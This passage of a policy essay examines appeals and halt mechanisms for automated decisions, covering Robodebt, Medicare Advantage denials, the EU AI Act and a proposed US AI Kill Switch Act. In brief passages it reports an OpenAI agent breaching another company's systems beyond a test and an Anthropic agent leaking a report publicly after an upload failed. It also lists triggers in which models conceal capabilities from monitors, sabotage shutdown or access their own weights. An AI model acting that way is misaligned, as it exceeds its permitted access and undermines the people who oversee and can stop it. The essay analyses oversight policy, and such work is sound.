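### How many mistakes appeals reach

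The number of wrong decisions an appeal system corrects depends on how many people use it:

corrected decisions = wrong decisions × share appealed × share of those reversed.

Suppose an agency makes 1,000 wrong decisions. If 10% of the people affected appeal and reviewers reverse 80% of those decisions, the agency corrects 80 and the other 920 stand, 900 of them because nobody appealed. Perfect reviewers would correct only 20 more, while doubling the number of appeals would correct another 80.

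The proportions are similar in Medicare Advantage, a US programme in which private insurers cover older and disabled people. The insurers often require approval before they pay for a treatment. In 2024 they wholly or partly denied 4.1 million requests, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research organisation. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and the insurers at least partly overturned 80.7% of the denials they appealed. Appeals changed about 380,000 denials, or 9% of the total, and about 3.6 million went unchallenged. The figures combine denials by people with those by software.

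More recent data cover only part of this calculation. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that the largest Medicare Advantage insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials of non-urgent requests in 2025. The earlier figure of 80.7% included urgent requests and smaller insurers, so the fall may not be an improvement. Insurers did not have to publish the share of denials that patients appealed, so nobody can calculate from these figures how many patients appeals helped.

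### What a high reversal rate can't measure

The people who appeal are not a random sample, so it doesn't follow that about 80% of all the 2024 denials were wrong. Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, in which case the remaining denials are more often correct. But patients who are very ill or have no one to help them may be less likely to appeal, and their denials could be wrong just as often or more often.

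The appeal figures alone barely narrow down what share of denials were wrong. Even if every reversal corrected a mistake and every denial the insurers upheld was right, the share could be anywhere from 9%, if all the unappealed denials were right, to 98%, if all of them were wrong. It is also doubtful that every reversal corrected a mistake, since KFF points out that some appeals may succeed because a doctor supplied a document missing from the original request.

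The reversal rate also varies widely with the type of care. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) examined requests made to 19 insurers in June 2024 for admission to skilled nursing facilities, where patients recover after a hospital stay. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* reports that patients and their doctors appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers overturned 95% of those. In a companion report, summarised by ASHE, a society of hospital engineers, the insurers overturned 36% of appealed denials for long-term care hospitals and 43% for inpatient rehabilitation. An overall average would therefore obscure the much higher reversal rate for skilled nursing facilities.

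HHS OIG treats the 95% as a reason to worry about the denials that nobody appealed, which seems right. Reviewing a random sample of 400 of those denials would give the share of mistakes to within about five percentage points. When Michigan reviewed its unappealed MiDAS fraud findings, it reversed about 70% of them, so the lack of an appeal was not a sign that the agency was right.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how little appeals can do when the rule behind the decisions is at fault. The Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the Royal Commission's account of how the scheme worked. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight. The Department of Human Services compared the earnings people reported with annual figures employers gave the tax office. If the two differed and the person did not resolve the difference, the software spread the employer's figure evenly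 over the period of employment, often a full year.

Michigan's agency made the same error, but over three months instead of up to a year. If an Australian employer had entered the whole tax year as the period of work, someone who earned A$26,000 between July and December and claimed benefits from January to June would appear to have hidden A$13,000 in earnings while unemployed.

The department had used tax data for years, but only as a reason to investigate further. Its officers manually reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year and could require employers to supply detailed pay records. Robodebt began with 866,857 discrepancies and left recipients to find the evidence. Some had to account for earnings from five years earlier, although the department's website had advised them to keep payslips for only six months. The department left its compliance team's phone number off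 the letters so that people would respond online. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% made contact. Those who did not respond could receive a debt calculated by averaging, often with a 10% penalty.

Before the scheme began, the department had evidence that the method was inaccurate. A summary of the Royal Commission's findings, released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, mentions an internal analysis from 2014 in which just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amounts staff calculated by hand. That year, lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation, also advised that averaging might not be lawful.

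Recipients could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which was separate from the department. On 8 March 2017, Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that averaged tax data could not prove a debt. Carney set aside the debt and directed the department to recalculate it from fortnightly pay records. A departmental lawyer found no grounds for appeal, and other tribunal members reached similar conclusions, but the department kept averaging tax data.

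Not appealing the rulings it lost helped the department to continue. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* explains that the tribunal did not publish its first-tier decisions, but an appeal to the second tier would have made the cases public. The department also did not tell other tribunal members about the rulings or its choice not to challenge them. Each new appellant had to make the argument again, usually without knowing that others had won with it.

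The manager responsible for appeals told the Royal Commission that she had not read the March 2017 decision. She explained that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year (The New Daily, *Official never read key robodebt ruling*, 2023).

The scheme collapsed only after people took the government to the Federal Court, which declared one of the debts invalid in November 2019, more than two and a half years after Carney's ruling. *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) counts 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people, and the scheme had raised most of them by the time of the court's declaration. The Royal Commission concluded that individual review "could make no impression" on a failure of that size.

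### The missing link

The tribunal was independent and its decisions bound the department, but only in the case before it. Carney's ruling overrode one debt. Halting the scheme required an interrupt, and a successful appeal did not oblige anyone to order one.

Carney argues that Australia has since restored adequate ways to correct individual errors but has neglected measures against systemic harm. A later dispute supports this argument, though it also shows some progress. It concerned how the department assigned earnings to fortnights when pay periods and benefit periods did not match, a different question from Robodebt's averaging. The tribunal and both sides agreed to treat a debt of A$806.16 owed by Matthew Chaplin, a former youth allowance recipient, as a test case. In August 2024 the tribunal ruled that the law did not permit the department's method, although the tribunal's own method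 produced exactly the same debt.

Chaplin appealed. In October the department paused most similar cases until the court had ruled. People with compelling personal reasons could ask for an earlier decision, but the department would make it using the method the tribunal had just rejected. Kyrou, the president of the tribunal that had replaced the old one, responded with a formal notice to ministers and an advisory council. In *Notice of Systemic Issue No 1 of 2024*, Kyrou (2024) asks whether an agency should follow the tribunal's interpretation in later cases unless it is overturned. In 2025 the Federal Court of Australia held that casual employees usually earn their income at the end of each hour, day or shift, depending on their contract.

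This time a published ruling led to a pause within two months. But the department chose to pause, and the tribunal's president could only report the problem. Someone still needs the authority to order a halt on the basis of a ruling.

### Turning appeals into a halt

One design counts reversals and triggers a halt when there are too many. For example, a welfare agency that normally reverses 10% of appealed suspensions could stop new suspensions whenever reviewers reverse 12 or more of the latest 50. At the normal rate, a batch of 50 would trigger a false alarm about once in 300 times. If a fault raised the rate to 40%, a batch would trigger the halt more than 99% of the time. The agency should count each type of decision separately, because a fault in one type might not show in the overall rate, as would happen with the nursing facility denials.

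Counting reversals is slow when few people appeal, and it is the wrong way to respond to a legal error. Carney's first ruling applied to every averaged debt, so waiting for 11 more rulings would only have added to the harm. Reviewers should therefore record why they reversed each decision. New evidence from the claimant may affect only that case, but a faulty data source or an unlawful rule should trigger an immediate hold on every action that depends on it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommends a simpler version, in which agencies identify significant tribunal decisions and bring them to senior officials, and the tribunal publishes them.

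The Australian Government accepted all 56 recommendations, at least in principle, according to its *Government Response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Two years after the commission's report, the welfare organisation ACOSS complained that some had not been implemented, according to Open Forum's *Key Robodebt RC recommendations still not implemented two years on*. Bringing a ruling to a senior official is also weaker than an automatic hold, because an official who wants the savings can read the ruling and continue the scheme anyway.

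A halt protects only people whose cases are still open. To help the rest, the agency needs to reopen similar cases without waiting for each person to ask. In the example of 1,000 wrong decisions, 600 might come from one faulty rule and 400 from unrelated mistakes. If a successful appeal leads the agency to find and correct all 600, and ordinary appeals correct 8% of the other 400, the agency fixes 632 decisions instead of the 80 that ordinary appeals alone would. It can find the 600 only if its log records which rule or model version produced each decision.

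The reviewers should also work outside the unit that made the decision. In Medicare Advantage, any denial that an insurer upholds on appeal goes automatically to an independent reviewer. Medicare Advantage insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in 2025, compared with 47% and 43% in two other US insurance markets that have no such automatic step. According to KFF, HHS OIG has suggested that the prospect of outside review makes insurers examine their denials more closely. This is a plausible explanation for the difference, but the markets serve different patients, so there may be other causes.

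An independent reviewer is not much use without access to the relevant documents. When Australia's Ombudsman investigated Robodebt in 2017, the Department of Social Services first withheld its 2014 legal advice, then falsely claimed that the concerns raised in it had led to changes in the scheme.

### Cost, delay and gaming

Divided among 400 people, 13,000 decisions a year is about 33 each, or fewer than one a week, so the complaint that they could not read them all is less convincing than it sounds. The staff had other work, but a few lawyers could have sorted the decisions by the reason for reversal and passed on any that rejected a method the department used in thousands of cases.

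Reopening old cases costs much more, and an agency may have to repay money it has already spent, but Robodebt suggests that waiting is worse. The government expected the scheme to save A$4.8 billion, but it saved about A$406 million and cost about A$971 million to run and wind back. Halting it earlier would have left far fewer debts to refund, though it would not have avoided all of that cost.

A stronger objection is that holding every similar case can delay answers people urgently need, as the Australian department recognised when it made exceptions to its 2024 pause. An agency can reduce this harm by holding only the actions that hurt people. For example, it can stop collecting disputed debts but still cancel those that are clearly wrong. Someone should also set a date for deciding whether to restart, because a temporary hold could otherwise last for years.

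If an appeal keeps a payment going, some people will appeal just to get the extra money. The agency can ask for it back if they lose, though it may be hard to recover from someone with little income. It can also decide obviously weak appeals first, so that those payments end sooner. The agency should measure how common such appeals are before it stops paying everyone during an appeal, because people who are entitled to the money would then go without it while they wait.

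Organisations can game appeals too. An agency can avoid a precedent by conceding a case just before a ruling, or by not challenging an unpublished ruling. A trigger based on reversals also gives in-house reviewers a reason to uphold bad decisions. Counting every concession as a reversal would remove the advantage of conceding, and sending a random sample of upheld and unappealed decisions to outside reviewers would expose bad decisions that in-house reviewers had upheld.

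## Who may order a stop, and who must keep one working?

When an Australian tribunal ruled against Robodebt's method in 2017, nobody had a duty to halt the scheme. Some newer laws and proposals place such a duty on the employee who reads a system's output or on their employer, and others place it on the company that built the system. A bill in the US Congress would let the government order a halt.

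### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 covers human oversight of high-risk systems. The duty falls mainly on providers, who must design each system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. A provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. According to the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the system must let its overseers do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate".

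| Point | What overseers must be able to do | In the welfare example |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | A caseworker knows that travel records miss land crossings, and notices if flags double in a week |
| (b) | Stay aware of automation bias | The caseworker knows that the words "high risk" may sway them |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | The caseworker doesn't read a score of 0.8 as proof of an overpayment |
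| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The caseworker keeps paying the claimant |
| (e) | Intervene, or interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state | A manager halts a batch of suspensions |

Only point (d), an override, and point (e), an interrupt, provide a way to stop anything. None of the five points is a gate, so a system that acts immediately while a person watches could satisfy all of them.

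Point (b) is probably the weakest. A provider could plausibly satisfy it with a warning on the screen, but Green's survey of the research found that automation bias persists even after training.

Point (e) requires the AI system to halt, but stopping the welfare agency's scoring model would not recall suspensions that the payment system has already accepted. A company that sells only the scoring model can't prevent this, but it can specify a second stop in the payment system as one of the measures the deployer should carry out.

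### Two people for a face match

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it.

The value of requiring two people to confirm a match depends on whether they judge it separately. If each person wrongly accepts 30% of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept 9% of them. But they are looking at the same two photographs, and if half of each person's mistakes happen because the faces look alike, both will accept about 17%. If the second person sees the first one's verdict and tends to agree with it, the figure could approach 30%.

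The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. In these areas a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border, so the exception can remove the second check where a mistake does the most damage. An exception limited to emergencies would have covered cases where a lone officer has to act quickly.

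### The deployer's duties

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Authority is probably the requirement that would change most workplaces. In Michigan, a consultancy proposed that examiners should need a manager's approval to disagree with the software. Examiners under that rule would arguably lack the necessary authority.

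*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports that teams often treat an organisation chart as sufficient proof of oversight. A chart can identify the overseer, but it can't show whether that person has ever stopped anything or what happened to them afterwards.

Deployers must also suspend a system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may put people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk. They must tell the provider or distributor and the regulator without undue delay. Robodebt's managers had no comparable duty. But the deployer judges whether it has such a reason, and an agency that saves money by continuing may be slow to conclude that it does.

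Article 26 lets an outside body, either a court or an administrative authority, stop police from using face recognition on recorded footage to search for a suspect. Police must request authorisation in advance or within 48 hours, except when they are first identifying a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the offence. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop immediately and delete the personal data linked to the search.

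Like the Act's logging rules, these duties have been delayed until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

### Speed, tests and independence

Articles 14 and 26 set no time limit for the "stop" button. A button that stops the system in 35 seconds and one that takes an hour could both satisfy the wording.

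These provisions also don't require anyone to practice stopping a system. Other parts of the Act require providers to test their systems, but a stop that passes those tests can still fail after the deployer connects the system to its own software. In September 2026, OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed when the company needed it.

The overseer can also belong to the business unit that profits from the system. Under Article 26, deployers are free to organise their own staff, so a caseworker may report to a manager whose savings target depends on suspensions. The rules for American stockbrokers' trading controls are stricter because they at least make the chief executive answerable for those controls.

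Article 14 is vague because it covers both exam-marking software and industrial robots, and no single time limit would suit both. It requires measures that match a system's risks, autonomy and context. Technical standards could add limits for particular uses, but a deployer can already write a maximum halt time and a regular drill into its contract with the provider.

### What companies say they will do

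In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which sets rules for how the company's own models should behave. Under the draft, models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the draft is meant to guide the development of models in 2027 and beyond. Microsoft was not yet using it in training.

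The rule about failing a task addresses a real problem. Anthropic's agent tried to publish a report on a public site after an internal upload failed. Giving up would have left the user with an unfinished task, which is usually easier to fix than a leak.

Training a model to accept shutdown should make emergencies rarer, but it does not provide an independent stop, because the stop then depends on the model behaving as its developers intended. The deployer still needs a way to end the process when the training has failed.

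*Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) describes an October essay in which Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argues that someone with the right authority must be able to halt a model at any time, even partway through its work. He wants companies to treat advanced models like powerful employees, who can make mistakes or come under an attacker's control. Companies already limit what such employees can access and keep records of what they do. For AI, he would put those controls outside the model, bar any model from checking its own work, and keep audits independent of the model under review.

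These principles fit the tests for technical and informational independence well. They are less helpful on organisational independence, because the company running the model chooses the authorised person. Nadella also argues that a company remains responsible for the models it deploys, whatever assurances the provider gives. This is sound advice for deployers, but it also serves the interests of Microsoft, which sells AI to many of them.

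No one outside Microsoft can enforce the code or the essay. If the company dropped a principle that proved expensive, its customers could complain or leave, but they could not make it keep the promise.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

A bill in the US Congress would make the ability to stop an AI system a legal requirement. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced it as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) reports that they introduced it days after OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had gone beyond a security test and compromised another AI company's systems.

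**Who is covered.** Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a company is covered if it meets three conditions:

- It operates an AI system whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at current US cloud prices, or a product that incorporates one.
- It offers that technology to others through a hosted service or similar means.
- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

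A large software company that builds on someone else's model could therefore be covered, while a developer that keeps its strongest model for internal use would not be covered for that model. Because the definition uses current prices, if the price of computing halved, a model that took $150 million of computing to develop would count as a $75 million model and no longer meet the definition. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would update the definitions every year, so it could correct this.

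**What companies must be able to do.** DHS would have 90 days to write rules requiring companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model's output, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. It would also have to consider whether a halt could disrupt critical infrastructure, along with milder measures such as slowing a model, disabling one capability, or moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version. That last measure resembles switching to the simple controller in the Simplex design.

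**What triggers an order.** Four kinds of event count as a "covered incident", provided they happen outside red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and other structured testing:

- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
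- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) without permission.

The last category is very broad. Coding agents often go further than their users asked, so on a literal reading, covered incidents might occur at a busy company every day. The company would have to report each one within 15 days of learning of it. DHS would probably need to narrow the definition to avoid receiving thousands of reports about deleted files.

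The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency, could order any action proportionate to the incident, up to a full shutdown. The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence but would not need their consent. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then verify compliance by audit or inspection and report the incident to Congress.

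The government would order the halt, but the company would still have to carry it out, so the order would not stop the model if the company's shutdown mechanism failed. If the model had copied its weights to someone else's computers, stopping the company's servers would leave the copy running.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary, who issued the order, to reconsider it, but would have to obey in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, so the company could wait up to a week after the order, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and does not specify what a company must prove before it restarts the model. It gives customers who lose the service no right of review.

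The maximum penalty for a violation is $2 million a day, or $20 million a day if the company violates an emergency order. A company that earned $500 million a year from its models would take in about $1.4 million a day, so it could not afford to defy an order for long. For a company that earned $50 billion a year, the higher penalty would be about 15% of daily revenue, which might be cheaper than shutting down. DHS could also ask the Attorney General to take the company to court.

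A violation caused by a "technical defect" does not count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This seems to include a broken off switch. A company whose shutdown failed during an emergency might avoid any penalty by repairing it within 30 days, so it would have less reason to test it beforehand. Requiring regular drills and excusing only the defects they uncover would give companies a better incentive.

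### Would it have applied to the cases behind it?

In the press release *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Rep. Ted Lieu's office presents the bill as a response to the OpenAI incident and to a June 2026 government order against two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The models' hacking abilities had alarmed officials. Lieu's office complains that the Department of Commerce had to "awkwardly use an export law" to shut the models down.

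The bill might not have applied to either. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the OpenAI breach began inside a test and involved a model the company had not released. The bill exempts structured testing and covers technology offered to others. A lawyer could argue that the model was no longer in a test once it left the controlled environment, but OpenAI still would not have been offering it to anyone. The sponsors' copy of the text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, which may explain the poor fit.

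In Anthropic's case, officials were worried about what the models could do. Under the bill, a dangerous ability is not a covered incident unless the model conceals it or misbehaves. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a supporter quoted in the release, describes a power to act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The bill's emergency section is narrower, because the Secretary must first determine that an incident has occurred.

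In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the new Congress started in January. Otherwise, someone will have to reintroduce it. A competing bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, deals with transparency, audits and incident reporting.

### Going to court first

Anthropic took a different approach in a bill that it circulated privately in Congress and that Politico published in October 2026. The bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite a part that would have overridden some state laws.

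| | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's circulated bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Secretary of Homeland Security | A court |
| What the government needs | A determination that a covered incident has occurred | Proof of an imminent catastrophic risk |
| When a court is involved | After the order, if the company asks | Before the model is blocked |
| More likely mistake | Halting a model that was safe | Leaving a dangerous model running |

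The two bills also differ on when the government may act. Under Anthropic's bill, it could go to court before anything had happened if it could prove that a catastrophe was close. Under the Kill Switch Act, it would have to wait for an incident, but even one that hurt no one would count.

How much the order of steps matters depends on what a delay costs. Let p be the chance that an alarm is justified, H the daily harm from leaving a dangerous model running, and D the daily harm from halting a safe one. If a court takes equally long either way, halting first is better when

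p × H > (1 − p) × D, or p > D ÷ (D + H).

The table shows how likely the alarm has to be, with invented figures and assuming that either measure would stop the harm.

| Measure | Harm if wrongful (D) | Halt first if p exceeds, for H = $1 billion a day | Halt first if p exceeds, for H = $10 million a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down the whole model | $50 million a day | 4.8% | 83% |
| Suspend one customer's account | $10,000 a day | 0.001% | 0.1% |

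An official could reasonably suspend one account on slight evidence, but would need strong evidence to shut down a widely used model over a moderate danger. A law could let officials order narrow measures themselves, but make a full shutdown lapse after a few days unless a court confirmed it.

### Who should hold the power?

One argument for letting the government order a stop is that a company loses revenue as soon as it halts its model, while much of the harm from continuing may fall on others. Mark Beall of The AI Policy Network, a group that supports the Kill Switch Act, argues that companies can also benefit from being able to stop, because developers who can shut down their agents will win more customers. That may be true over several years, but Knight Capital had no working stop even though its own money was at stake.

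Companies have better information than the government and can act faster. An engineer can see a model's behaviour directly, whereas DHS might first learn of an incident from the company's own account, in a report that arrives up to 15 days later. The bill would let DHS demand documents and testimony, which would help an investigation but probably not a decision that has to be made within the hour. It makes sense for companies to keep the first stop and for the government to have a second for cases in which a company will not act.

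A government could also misuse the power, for instance to punish a company that had offended it. Any order must be proportionate, Congress would receive a report and a court could review the order, but most of these protections apply only after the halt. Outsiders would also find it hard to judge whether an order was justified, because the bill exempts the non-public information that companies submit from freedom of information laws. Without the bill, however, officials could still shut down models under laws written for other purposes, as they did in June with an export law.

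Another criticism is that waiting for 10 deaths or $100 million in damage means acting too late. The other three triggers in the Kill Switch Act largely answer this because they require no damage, but they are harder to establish than a death count. Proving that a model concealed an "intention", for example, would require a reliable way to find out what its intentions were. These earlier triggers therefore leave an official much more room for judgement.

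A wrongful halt also hurts people who had no part in the dispute. The June order made Anthropic cut off its two leading models worldwide, according to The Stack's *Microsoft CEO warns over concentrated AI model dependency, “hollowed out” firms*. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) warns that a sudden shutdown could interrupt businesses that depend on a model and can't switch to another. Nadella advises against relying on a single model for any important outcome.

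A backup model works well for one company, but if every customer of a halted model switched to the same rival at once, the rival might not have enough computers to serve them all. Backups also need testing, because a second model may handle the same instructions differently. For a hospital or a welfare agency, a simpler fallback may be safer, such as following a paper procedure or reusing last week's payment file.

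The Kill Switch Act is also a poor guide to the mistakes that automated systems make about ordinary people. HMRC matched travel records, Michigan's fraud system applied fixed rules, and Robodebt averaged tax data. None of these systems needed $100 million of computing, and turning off every frontier model in the United States would not have restored any family's Child Benefit. Each agency needed someone inside it with the authority to stop the work and a duty to use that authority.
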